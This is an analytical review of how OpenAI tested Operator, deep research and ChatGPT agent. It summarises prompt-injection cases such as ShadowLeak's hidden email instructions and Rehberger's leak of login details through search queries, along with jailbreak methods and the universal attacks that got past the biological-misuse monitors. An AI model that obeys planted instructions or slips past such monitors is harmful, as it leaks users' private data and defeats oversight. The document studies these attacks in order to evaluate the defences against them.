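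Some of OpenAI's safeguards worked. When Rehberger tried to make Operator change information in an account, it nearly always asked the user to confirm first. His successful attack avoided the kinds of action that usually led to a confirmation. OpenAI had tested confirmations on 607 tasks and found that Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. But those tasks covered types of action that OpenAI had already classed as risky, such as sending an email, so the result is little evidence of how well confirmations prevent leaks through other types of action.

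Rehberger's experience suggests that the one-day repair may not have been typical. His early tests triggered the monitor, so he waited a few days and tried again, and this time it did not stop him, though he had also been improving his attack. He sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published, and the demonstrations kept working for roughly two of those weeks. In its launch post, OpenAI had described a process for adding suspicious patterns to the monitor within hours. The process may be that fast when the company's own testers report a finding, but slower when the attack comes from outside.

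He asked OpenAI to release the monitor's code, or at least more details, so that researchers could evaluate it. That would help outsiders find the monitor's blind spots, but it would help attackers find them too. Jun Kokatsu, another security researcher who found weaknesses in the product, ended his slides, *Operating Operator*, by warning that users will want more autonomy and fewer confirmations. He added that evaluations may make this look feasible, but "we can only evaluate risks we know about".

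### The developer version of March 2025

On 11 March OpenAI opened Operator's model to selected developers through its API, which lets them call the model from their own software. It added a dated note to the existing system card instead of publishing a new one. This was good practice because anyone who looked up the card would see that the product had changed.

The note listed four new risks. The model would make more mistakes outside a browser, where it had less practice. Developers could now edit the system message, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request, which made jailbreaks easier. An agent running on someone's own operating system would encounter more hostile text and could do more damage if it followed that text. Automation would allow spam and fraud at a larger scale.

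OpenAI then described further red teaming, in which developers tried to jailbreak the model, looked for harmful mistakes outside the browser and checked whether it skipped confirmations. OpenAI listed prompt injection on a local operating system and large-scale misuse among the new risks but not among the subjects of the red teaming, though it may well have tested both. Its launch announcement, *New tools for building agents* (2025), mentioned "additional safety evaluations and red teaming" for local operating systems, again without results. Neither document gives the number of testers, their hours or a success rate.

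OpenAI concluded that the existing safeguards helped to reduce risk, but that mistakes and misuse by developers were still possible and careful oversight by developers was essential. The evidence easily supports this modest claim, but the claim would do little to help a developer decide whether to run the model on a company laptop. The capability result on OSWorld is more useful. The model completed only 38.1% of tasks, and OpenAI recommended human oversight outside the browser.

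An outside test soon supplied some of the missing information. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran Operator on a Linux desktop connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, a setup much closer to the developer version than to the original browser product. They paired nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software, with 24 malicious goals and tested each pairing in four variants, for 864 cases. They ran every case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

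Attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases when the simulated user refused every time Operator raised a safety warning or asked permission for part of the attack, and in 30.9% when the user approved everything. Operator was the most secure agent in the main comparison at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it was about as vulnerable as the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where attacks succeeded in 31.2% of cases.

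Liao and colleagues also ran 50 of the most dangerous cases from start to finish. Safety checks stopped 30 of them, and five attacks succeeded. Four runs never reached the planted text, so the checks stopped about two-thirds of the remaining 46. That is far below 99%, although it doesn't directly measure the monitor's recall, and the researchers had picked cases that often succeeded against other agents.

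Their main rates probably overstate the danger of ordinary use, because they placed the agent directly on the page that contained the attack and assumed that the planted text matched the user's task. But they wrote their attacks from a general template and did not tune them to Operator, so a determined attacker might do better.

### The o3 version of May 2025

On 23 May OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on its newer o3. Developers kept the older model, so test results for one version no longer automatically applied to the other. OpenAI (2025) published the details in an addendum to the o3 system card. Most of the addendum consists of earlier tests run again.

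| Test | January model | May model |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible to prompt injection (lower is better) | 23% | 20% |
| Asked for confirmation when needed | 92% | 94% |
| Refused illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refused harmless requests (lower is better) | 30% | 13% |
| Monitor's recall on known attacks | 99% | No new figure |

The difference between 23% and 20% is about one scenario out of 31. The 95% interval for 6 of 31 runs from about 9% to 36% and overlaps almost entirely with the interval for the January model, so the new model may have been more resistant, less resistant or the same. OpenAI called its susceptibility "reduced" and did not repeat the number of scenarios, which appeared only in the January card. VentureBeat then reported that susceptibility had decreased from 23% to 20%, also without giving the number of scenarios.

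The fall in unnecessary refusals looks more substantial, and harmful compliance didn't rise on the same tests. The addendum's StrongREJECT comparison is doubtful. It lists the January model's score as 0.37 and the new model's as 0.97, but in the January card 0.37 was the score of ordinary GPT-4o, and Operator's was 0.66. OpenAI labelled the measure differently in May, which might explain the change, but an exact match with the neighbouring column looks more like a copying error. If it was one, the table exaggerates the improvement.

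OpenAI also reviewed nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data and found "a low level of residual risk". It did not report how many of the nine leaked anything. Even if none did, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 28%, so the conclusion must be based mainly on OpenAI's judgement and on its other safeguards, such as confirmations.

OpenAI did not retest the monitor, which was unchanged and which it now called the "primary layer of defense". It had measured the monitor only on attacks found before the January launch. The change of model was arguably no reason to test it again, because the monitor reads the screen, and a hostile web page looks the same whichever model is browsing. But by May OpenAI had Rehberger's report and four months of real use to draw on, and it still reran the same prompt injection test and reported no results for attacks discovered after the launch.

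The addendum does not describe any new external red teaming of o3 Operator, though some may have taken place. If OpenAI was relying on the January campaign, the outside testers had attacked a different model with an early set of safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues had also warned that findings from a single exercise may no longer hold once the developer updates the system. OpenAI changed the system again less than two months later, when it combined Operator with its research agent and a terminal in ChatGPT agent.

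## February to September 2025: OpenAI's deep research before and after it could read email

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025, ten days after Operator. A user types a question, and the agent spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web, reading what it finds and running code before returning a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. At launch it could read only the open web and files the user uploaded, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025).

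Even an agent that only reads, and can't shop or send messages, can leak private information. Opening a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the address in that request can include private data. This risk mattered less while deep research had access to little private data. In June 2025, more than three months after publishing the product's system card, OpenAI let deep research read users' email.

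### A card 23 days after the launch

OpenAI released deep research to Pro subscribers first, without a system card. A day later, it said in a note added to its launch post that it had already done "rigorous safety testing" and rated the model as Medium risk, and that it would publish a card when it opened deep research to the cheaper Plus plan. It published the card and opened access to Plus subscribers on 25 February.

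Medium is a rating under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, which at the time covered weapons, hacking, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating was Medium or lower with safeguards in place. Like Anthropic's ASL-2, a Medium rating does not measure resistance to prompt injection.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, complained that the launch came without "even any brief discussion of red teaming". He asked whether OpenAI had run automated tests but not yet red-teamed the agent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted him in *We're in Deep Research*, thought the release went against the spirit of the safety commitments AI companies had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. A public petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, called on OpenAI to publish the system card at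 once.

Mowshowitz asked OpenAI for an explanation and reported that the company tested models before even a limited release, but considered itself obliged to publish safety information only when a model reached Plus, free or API users. This policy has some merit, since Pro users could make only 100 queries a month and a small release is easier to monitor. But anyone willing to pay $200 a month could join, and subscribers had to decide what to upload without knowing how the agent handled hostile pages. OpenAI had also published Operator's card at launch, when it was also limited to Pro users.

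OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". The card does not identify those risks or date the results, so Brundage's question has only a partial answer. The card's web page says OpenAI did external red teaming before "releasing deep research", which could mean either release.

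### What the external red teamers tried

OpenAI worked with "groups of external red teamers" but did not name them. It asked them to examine personal information, disallowed content and what it called regulated, dangerous and risky advice. They also tried prompt injections and jailbreaks. OpenAI did not disclose how many people took part, how many hours they worked or how many attacks they tried.

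The testers got past some refusals with simple, familiar methods such as role play, euphemisms, deliberate misspellings, Morse code and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits. One tester used the agent to find the social media and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence. A research agent saves the user the work of finding and compiling such information, though much of it may already have been public. OpenAI responded to this kind of risk with updated policies, more refusal training and monitoring. It did not report whether the same testers attacked the retrained version.

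OpenAI also ran a separate exercise on risky advice, such as help with planning an attack. Red teamers wrote conversations that drew out behaviour they considered unsafe, then ranked the answers of several models, all with browsing on. They judged deep research safer than GPT-4o 59.2% of the time and safer than o3-mini, a small reasoning model, 45.4% of the time (both ±3.9 percentage points). OpenAI did not report the number of comparisons, but if these are 95% margins and the comparisons were independent, there were roughly 600 for each pair of models.

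A ranking doesn't show how safe any of the models was, since a model can beat GPT-4o most of the time and still give plenty of dangerous answers. OpenAI turned the conversations into an automated test that gives a better idea:

| Model | Share of answers graded as not unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| o3-mini | 61% |
| Deep research | 67% |
| o1 | 68% |

About a third of deep research's answers were unsafe in these conversations, which people had written to make models fail. Deep research did better than o3-mini on the automated test, but human testers ranked it below o3-mini. Perhaps the human testers marked deep research down for giving more detail, while the automatic grader only sorted answers into safe and unsafe.

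Deep research scored much better, 0.93 out of 1, on the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark. But OpenAI averaged this score over all jailbreak techniques, whereas it had scored Operator on only the most effective tenth. It explained that the earlier, stricter measure was more sensitive to grading errors. GPT-4o scored 0.89 by the new method, up from 0.37, so any difference between deep research's score and Operator's would mostly reflect the change in method.

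### A prompt injection test without theft

OpenAI named two harms that prompt injection could cause in deep research. An attacker could make the agent give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product, or reveal private information. OpenAI's example of private information was an API key, a kind of password for software, that a user had pasted into a question about code.

It then built a new test in which the attacker had one of five goals. Each goal had about 200 text samples and roughly 30 to 40 multimodal ones, which combine text with other material such as images. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded before and after OpenAI's mitigations.

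| Attacker's goal | Text, before | Text, after | Multimodal, before | Multimodal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with an answer such as "hacked" | 4.04% | 0% | 9.38% | 0% |
| End with an answer such as "access granted" | 3.13% | 0% | 10.71% | 0% |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.50% | 0.51% | 18.52% | 2.63% |
| Recommend or advertise a website | 3.05% | 0% | 5.41% | 0% |
| Carry out an irrelevant translation | 1.51% | 0% | 13.51% | 0% |

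Converting the results into counts gives 30 successes in 986 text attacks before the mitigations and 1 in 985 afterwards. Successful multimodal attacks fell from 18 of 161 to 1 of 181. The mitigations clearly helped against these attacks, though the multimodal results for single goals are imprecise. An attack that fails in all 35 attempts could still succeed about 8% of the time, by the formula for small clean tests.

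The text attacks were weak. They failed 97% of the time even against a model without the extra safety training, so the test can't show much about determined attackers. OpenAI did not disclose who wrote the attacks, how many times each was tried or whether anyone adapted them to the trained model.

None of the five goals involved stealing data, which is the larger gap. The website recommendation is a realistic example of the first harm, and the other goals are mostly harmless stand-ins. Stand-ins are useful because a computer can grade them easily, and a model that writes "hacked" because of an instruction on a web page has plainly obeyed the attacker. But they are a poor guide to how easily an attacker could steal data. Theft may be harder, because the model may recognise a request for private information as suspicious. It may also be easier, because there is hardly ever a good reason to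 end a research report with "hacked", while an attacker can invent a plausible business reason for requesting private information.

OpenAI relied partly on a defence outside the model to prevent data theft. It wrote that "we do not allow deep research to navigate to or construct arbitrary URLs", and that this prevented the agent from putting an API key into a web address. This design is sensible because it should work even when an injection has changed the model's behaviour. However, OpenAI published no test of it. The injection table didn't test it either, because every attack in the table aimed to affect what the agent wrote in its answer.

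OpenAI's conclusion about the table was suitably narrow. It said the model had performed well "on this evaluation", but some real attacks would be more advanced, so some risk remained. OpenAI did not qualify its statement about URLs in this way.

### From GitHub to Gmail in four weeks

OpenAI began linking deep research to users' accounts in May. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the GitHub connector launched on 8 May, SharePoint and OneDrive on 12 May, and Dropbox on 15 May. On 4 June OpenAI added Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar and others in beta, and let some customers build their own connectors. By then some queries ran on a lighter version of deep research that OpenAI had introduced in April, based on o4-mini. The injection scores in the card came from the o3-based model.

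Access to Gmail changed the risk in two ways. A mailbox holds a great deal of private information, and any stranger can put text into it by sending an email. In February, an attacker had to get the agent to visit a hostile page, and the user had to have supplied something worth stealing. With Gmail connected, an attacker could deliver the attack in a single email to a mailbox that already held valuable data.

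Johann Rehberger, who had broken Operator in February, found that OpenAI had taken the precaution of limiting custom connectors to two functions, search and fetch, so the agent couldn't use one to delete or change data. But the agent could still send data out in a search query. In tests described in Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, he connected deep research to a project-management tool and to a server he had built. Prompted by planted instructions, the agent took login details from several project tickets and included them in a query to his server. The agent didn't need to open a web address to do this, so a rule about URLs would not have stopped the leak.

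### ShadowLeak

Two weeks after the Gmail connector appeared, the security company Radware reported a way to steal data through it. Its *ShadowLeak* describes an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked deep research to go through the mailbox, the agent read the email, collected personal details from another message and sent them to a web address the researchers controlled. The user did not have to open the email or approve anything. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer watching its own network would not have noticed.

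| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Deep research launches for Pro users |
| 25 February | OpenAI publishes the card and opens access to Plus users |
| 8 to 15 May | First connectors, for code and file storage |
| 4 June | Gmail and Outlook connectors in beta |
| 18 June | Radware reports the flaw through Bugcrowd, a service for reporting bugs |
| Early August | OpenAI fixes the flaw |
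| 3 September | OpenAI acknowledges the flaw and marks it as resolved |
| 18 September | Radware publishes an advisory |

The agent's defences stopped Radware's first attempts. The agent recognised blunt requests as malicious, and some of its attempts to open the researchers' address failed. Radware's advisory gave a success rate of about half for a simple version of the attack, and its longer account gave 100% for the final version. Radware didn't say how many runs either figure was based on. It also sells protection for AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to make the flaw sound serious. But the flaw was real, and OpenAI accepted the report through its bug bounty programme and fixed the problem.

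OpenAI fixed the flaw six or seven weeks after the first report, and Radware complained that nobody told it when the fix went in. A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. That's only mildly reassuring, since Radware also argued that victims would have found almost no trace of an attack. OpenAI was better placed to look for traces in its own logs, but its statement to The Record did not mention doing so.

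Radware's findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement about URLs. The researchers got the agent to build an address containing personal data and open it, which the restriction was supposed to prevent. They also reported finding nothing comparable to OpenAI's existing checks on image links that restricted where the agent could send data.

The restriction may have worked in February and weakened when OpenAI changed the product. It may have applied to links the agent found on the web but not to links in a connected mailbox. Or it may never have been as strict as OpenAI's wording suggested, which would fit the researchers' observation that attempts to open their address failed only some of the time. ShadowLeak shows that nobody should have relied on the statement in June, but it does not prove that the statement was false when OpenAI made it, because neither company has published enough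 to establish which explanation is right.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026), OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, but a Radware researcher reported a way around it in September, which OpenAI closed in mid-December. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* later described a broader check that detects when information from the conversation is about to reach a third party, then blocks the request or asks the user. The check covers both searches and page visits in deep research. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called the URL defences in OpenAI's paper a significant improvement but warned that small leaks were still possible.

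### Did any card cover the connected mailbox?

No public card or addendum appears to report red teaming of deep research with a mailbox connected. The deep research card is still dated 25 February 2025 on OpenAI's safety site, and its web page lists no addendum on connectors. The release note of 4 June lists the supported services and the countries where they were available, but does not mention any safety tests.

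The closest thing to a disclosure is OpenAI's undated developer guide, *Deep research*. In it, OpenAI warns that combining private data with web search can lead to data theft, and that no automated filter will catch every case. It recommends doing the public research first, then giving the agent access to private data with web search off. This is good advice and addresses the combination that ShadowLeak exploited, but the guide concerns the API versions of the models and contains no test results.

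OpenAI may have red-teamed the Gmail connector thoroughly without publishing anything, and its limits on custom connectors suggest that someone had thought about the threats. But ShadowLeak shows that any such testing either missed this attack or didn't lead to a fix before release. The February results, however good, can't support a claim about the connected product, because they came from a test with different data at risk and different ways in for an attacker.

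In June, OpenAI could have published a dated note, like the one on Operator's card, saying that the agent now read email and whether anyone had tested it that way. This would have taken little work, whereas OpenAI could reasonably object that it can't write a new card for every feature. It released connectors on four dates in four weeks, and most users would never have read four addenda.

On 17 July OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT agent, which launched with restrictions such as disabled memory. In the card, OpenAI listed data theft from a connector as a risk, but the prompt injection scores it published came from browser tests. Radware had reported ShadowLeak, a flaw in deep research, a month earlier, and OpenAI had not yet fixed it.

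## July 2025: how ChatGPT agent was tested against biological misuse

ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The framework counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. OpenAI has promised not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

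OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached this threshold, but it chose the label as a precaution because a series of small improvements had brought its models close. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Boaz Barak thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards.

The decision made the red teaming much more important. In April, OpenAI could still write that its models were safe to release because of their own limitations. From July, it no longer assumed that the model was too weak to help someone do serious harm, so it had to show that the safeguards worked.

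### What the safeguards had to stop

OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts first considered two ways an attacker might use the agent to acquire or make a known biological threat, one involving a novice and the other an expert. They then mapped the steps an attacker would take with a known respiratory virus, and concluded that the attacker would have to keep consulting the model for weeks or months. Much of OpenAI's later argument depends on this estimate, because such prolonged use would give the company time to notice the attacker and close the account.

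ChatGPT agent had several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checked all the agent's traffic for biology-related content and passed anything relevant to a second model, the reasoning monitor, which determined whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI also scanned conversations for signs of abuse, and its staff could ban users or, in extreme cases, report them to law enforcement.

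OpenAI published scores for most of these layers. The model alone responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs, and to 96.9% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic. The classifier caught 96% of biology content. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, and about a third of its alarms were false.

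Multiplying the two failure rates (12.1% × 16.2%, or about 2%) gives an unreliable estimate of how many of the hardest prompts would get past both the model and the monitor. The rates come from different test sets, and the failures may not be independent, because someone who writes a jailbreak will try to fool both at once. The monitor's test set also included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so its score may understate how well it catches ordinary misuse and overstate how well it catches attacks that nobody had invented yet. OpenAI arranged several attacks on the whole system, which are better evidence.

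### Attacks on the whole system

| Testers | Effort disclosed | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 specialists | 179 submissions, no hours | Pre-release version with early system protections | 16 submissions over OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | ChatGPT agent, version not specified | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | Four rounds, no hours | Prototypes, starting with o3 and an older set of safeguards | Seven universal attacks |
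| CAISI | None | Prototypes | No biological findings in the card |

The 16 specialists came from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network. All had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had taken part in OpenAI's earlier biological red teaming. They used a pre-release version of the web product, with the model's safety training and early versions of the monitors in place. Every conversation used tools such as the browser. Each tester chose a scoring sheet that represented part of the threat model and tried to score as high as possible.

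Testers made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 complaints that the agent had been too cautious. Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds. Dividing 16 by 179 doesn't give the attack success rate, because the total leaves out failed attempts and includes the 69 submissions that weren't meant as examples of successful attacks.

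Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It did not disclose how many fell into each group, so readers cannot tell whether the specialists had found mostly real vulnerabilities or the scoring sheets were too strict. The campaign was meant to find universal jailbreaks, but OpenAI did not report whether any of the 16 was one.

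FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found three weaknesses that let it bypass some layers of the safeguards but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also thought this approach was more robust than checking only the final answer, because the monitor could take the model's intent into account. FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. This is useful outside evidence, but 40 hours of testing is one person's working week, and the threat model involves an attacker who persists for weeks or months. OpenAI did not disclose how many people shared the 40 hours or whether it had fixed the three weaknesses.

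UK AISI found the most serious problems. It identified seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, during which OpenAI patched the system. The institute first tested OpenAI's o3 model with an older set of safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. UK AISI could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which ordinary attackers can't.

The count of seven does not measure how many vulnerabilities an outsider would have found in the released product, because the privileged access and the older safeguards both made the work easier. But the attacks still worked after a change of model and at least some changes to the safeguards, which suggests that they exploited a fairly general weakness. OpenAI supplied the institutes' questions, so the exercise also depended on the company choosing the right dangers to ask about.

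OpenAI also used the red teamers to test its bans. For two days it sent their traffic through its usual enforcement process, which queued every active red teamer for human review, and staff then banned them all. This is a good result, but red teamers are easy to spot because they spend whole days asking for forbidden things, and OpenAI did not report that any of them had tried to hide by spacing out their questions or opening new accounts. OpenAI listed measures against repeat offenders among its safeguards but reported no test of them. It also did not report how long the bans took, which Clymer and colleagues would need to know to count bans as a delay to the attacker, as they propose.

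### Capability tests on versions without refusals

Other testers described in the card used a helpful-only version of the agent, so their results show what it could do rather than how well the safeguards worked.

Eight staff of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the agent performed at about the level of o3 on most tasks, and better when a task required finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that type, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get at least four right about one time in twenty, so this is only suggestive evidence of an improvement. Two SecureBio virologists also spent about 10 hours on manual red teaming. They concluded that the agent could handle more parts of a complicated request at once than earlier models, and that this gave a malicious user a clearer path to harm.

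The virologists were also supposed to judge how willing the agent was to answer high-risk questions. But OpenAI said the whole SecureBio exercise used the helpful-only version. That version was trained not to refuse, so its willingness to answer is weak evidence of how willing the version released to customers was.

SecureBio's work also shows that an agent's configuration can change during a test. Partway through, the agent stopped working through long chains of searches and code and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the change, since the scores alone would have made the agent look weaker than it was.

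OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend 3 to 5 hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought the agent would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still lack practical skills, they said, and the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The experts were more worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

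Experts from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security, tested whether a version of ChatGPT agent without mitigations could help design new biological threats. They found that it could summarise published research well but did not help significantly beyond existing resources.

### The novice study

OpenAI ran one more safeguard test to see how much the agent would help people who knew little biology. It first tried the method on experienced red teamers without a biosafety background. A vendor then recruited contractors with training in other sciences or technical fields.

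Each participant spent at least a day getting familiar with the agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. For one quiz they could use search engines and other resources but no language model, and for the other they could also use ChatGPT agent. One quiz was about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other was about anthrax. The table gives the average scores with OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals.

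| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The group sizes suggest that 48 people took the abrin quiz with the agent and the anthrax quiz without it, while 38 did the reverse. If so, five of the 38 have no anthrax score, and OpenAI did not explain why. It also did not say whether the table combines both waves of participants.

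OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. At 0.6, the average person with the agent would score higher than about 73% of the people without it. Based on the intervals in the table, that would be a gain of about 13 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz.

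The study could easily have missed smaller effects. With groups of this size, a standard one-sided test would detect a true effect of 0.6 about 85% of the time, but an effect of 0.3 less than 40% of the time.

OpenAI then reported a different test, of whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as high as the observed one if the true effect were exactly 0.6, so a low p-value, such as 0.01, would have been alarming evidence of a larger effect. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, and OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect in this setting.

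A high p-value normally means only that a test failed to find an effect, but these are close enough to 1 to be evidence against a large one. If the true effect were 0.6, a result as low as the one for abrin would occur about 5% of the time, and one as low as the one for anthrax about 1% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% or 99% chance that the agent is harmless. OpenAI's conclusion about a large effect is reasonable, though the abrin result only barely supports it.

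The test still assumes that the agent gives no dangerous help unless there is evidence that it does, which is the wrong default for a safety study. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect were above about 1.1, or roughly 25 points on the abrin quiz. A more cautious test would assume that the agent gives dangerous help until there is evidence that the help falls below some tolerable level.

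Publishing an interval for the effect would also have helped. A rough calculation from the table gives a d of 0.26 for abrin, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.69, and a d of −0.03 for anthrax, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to 0.41. The data are compatible with both no help and moderate help. The calculation ignores that the same people took both quizzes, but this matters little for either comparison on its own.

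### Is leaking information bit by bit low risk?

An attacker who can't get a full answer might ask a long series of innocent-looking questions, perhaps in separate sessions, and combine the answers. OpenAI listed this as a remaining risk but judged it low. It said the novice study had "demonstrated" that the risk was low, because the participants were "unable to gain significant uplift".

The study offers some support for this. Participants had to answer 10 to 15 questions with the agent's help, so they probably collected information in pieces, and they gained little from it. They used a pre-release version of the product rather than a helpful-only model. If the low scores came from refusals and blocked answers, the safeguards were working.

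But "demonstrated" is far too strong. The statistics rule out a large effect but not a moderate one, and "unable to gain significant uplift" would suggest to most readers that the study had found no meaningful help. The time scale is also wrong, because the attacker in OpenAI's own threat model persists for weeks or months, while participants had an hour per quiz after a day or more of practice. An hour is too short to test whether someone can build up dangerous knowledge over many sessions, and OpenAI did not report asking anyone to try.

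Another problem is that the quizzes covered a toxin and a bacterium, while OpenAI built its detailed threat model around a respiratory virus. The study also did not test the second pathway, in which an expert uses the agent, even though an expert would be better at judging which innocent questions to ask and how the answers fit together.

OpenAI had been more careful when it described the study itself, calling it an imperfect proxy for the real world that gave "some additional reassurance". The evidence supports about that much, but not OpenAI's use of the same study as proof about a slow leak. In August, OpenAI repeated the slow-leak claim in its system card for GPT-5, a different model, without reporting a new novice study among that model's safeguard tests.

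The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found much more uplift in a study with a different task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that non-experts who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. UK AISI gave a range of 2.8 to 7.9, presumably a 95% interval. By a common rough conversion, an odds ratio of 4.7 corresponds to a d of about 0.85, well above OpenAI's threshold for a large effect.

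UK AISI's result shows that AI can help non-experts a lot with some biological tasks, so one pair of hour-long quizzes is a weak basis for calling the risk low. It doesn't refute OpenAI's result, because UK AISI did not name the models or say whether their safeguards were on, and writing a protocol is a different task from answering a quiz.

### Was the risk sufficiently minimized?

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe biological harm. This conclusion is well scoped in some ways. OpenAI tied it to a particular threat model, named persistent questioning as the main danger, and acknowledged that someone may find an unknown universal jailbreak after launch. It accepted that possibility because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people looking for them might get banned, and it expected to learn of publicly discovered ones and fix them through its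 bug bounty and its rapid repair programme.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI made a stronger claim, that with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Red teaming cannot prove that such harm is impossible, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the admission about unknown jailbreaks. The more modest version is the better one to rely on.

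The claim that jailbreaks are hard to find is plausible but poorly measured. UK AISI found seven, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI then wrote that it "will share our updated system with them for further testing", so UK AISI had not yet retested the final system at publication. UK AISI had worked in rounds, so it had probably tested some of the earlier patches. But readers can't tell how many of the seven it found in the last round, or whether each took longer to find than the one before. If the seventh took ten times as long to find as the first, that would be good evidence that few were left.

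The 16 specialists had also tested early versions of the monitors, and OpenAI did not report that they retested the repaired ones. Repairs should make a system safer, but the external results describe systems with known weaknesses, while OpenAI's conclusion is about a later system in which it believed it had fixed them.

Bans help most against an attacker who uses one account for months, which is the kind OpenAI had in mind. They would be less effective against someone with several accounts. OpenAI also promised to fix publicly discovered jailbreaks, but someone planning an attack has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. OpenAI's searches of its own traffic could reveal a secret jailbreak, but only if its monitoring detected something the jailbreak was designed to hide. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) gives 29 July, 12 days after launch, as the start of testing, so the bounty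 had produced no evidence by launch.

One remaining risk was that users could sometimes glimpse forbidden information in the agent's activity log, or in a summary of its reasoning, before a monitor blocked the final answer. OpenAI believed the exposed information would contain too little practical detail to cause harm, but cited no test of this.

It's also difficult to say what would have counted as failure, because *sufficiently minimize* has no numerical threshold. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, had already called the standard "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, because one could say the same of any dangerous capability at any level. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee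 of the board oversees the process. The group relied on OpenAI's unpublished internal report, so it may have had better evidence than the public did, but outsiders can't verify that.

### What UK AISI found later

The first sign of how well the July repairs worked came in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with the same monitors as ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did not test them again separately. UK AISI found several jailbreaks that defeated GPT-5's own refusals, and one of them got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the GPT-5 card. This shows that the monitors still had a gap less than a month after OpenAI judged them sufficient for ChatGPT agent. It doesn't prove that the same attack would have worked on the agent, because GPT-5 is a different model and UK AISI again had inside information.

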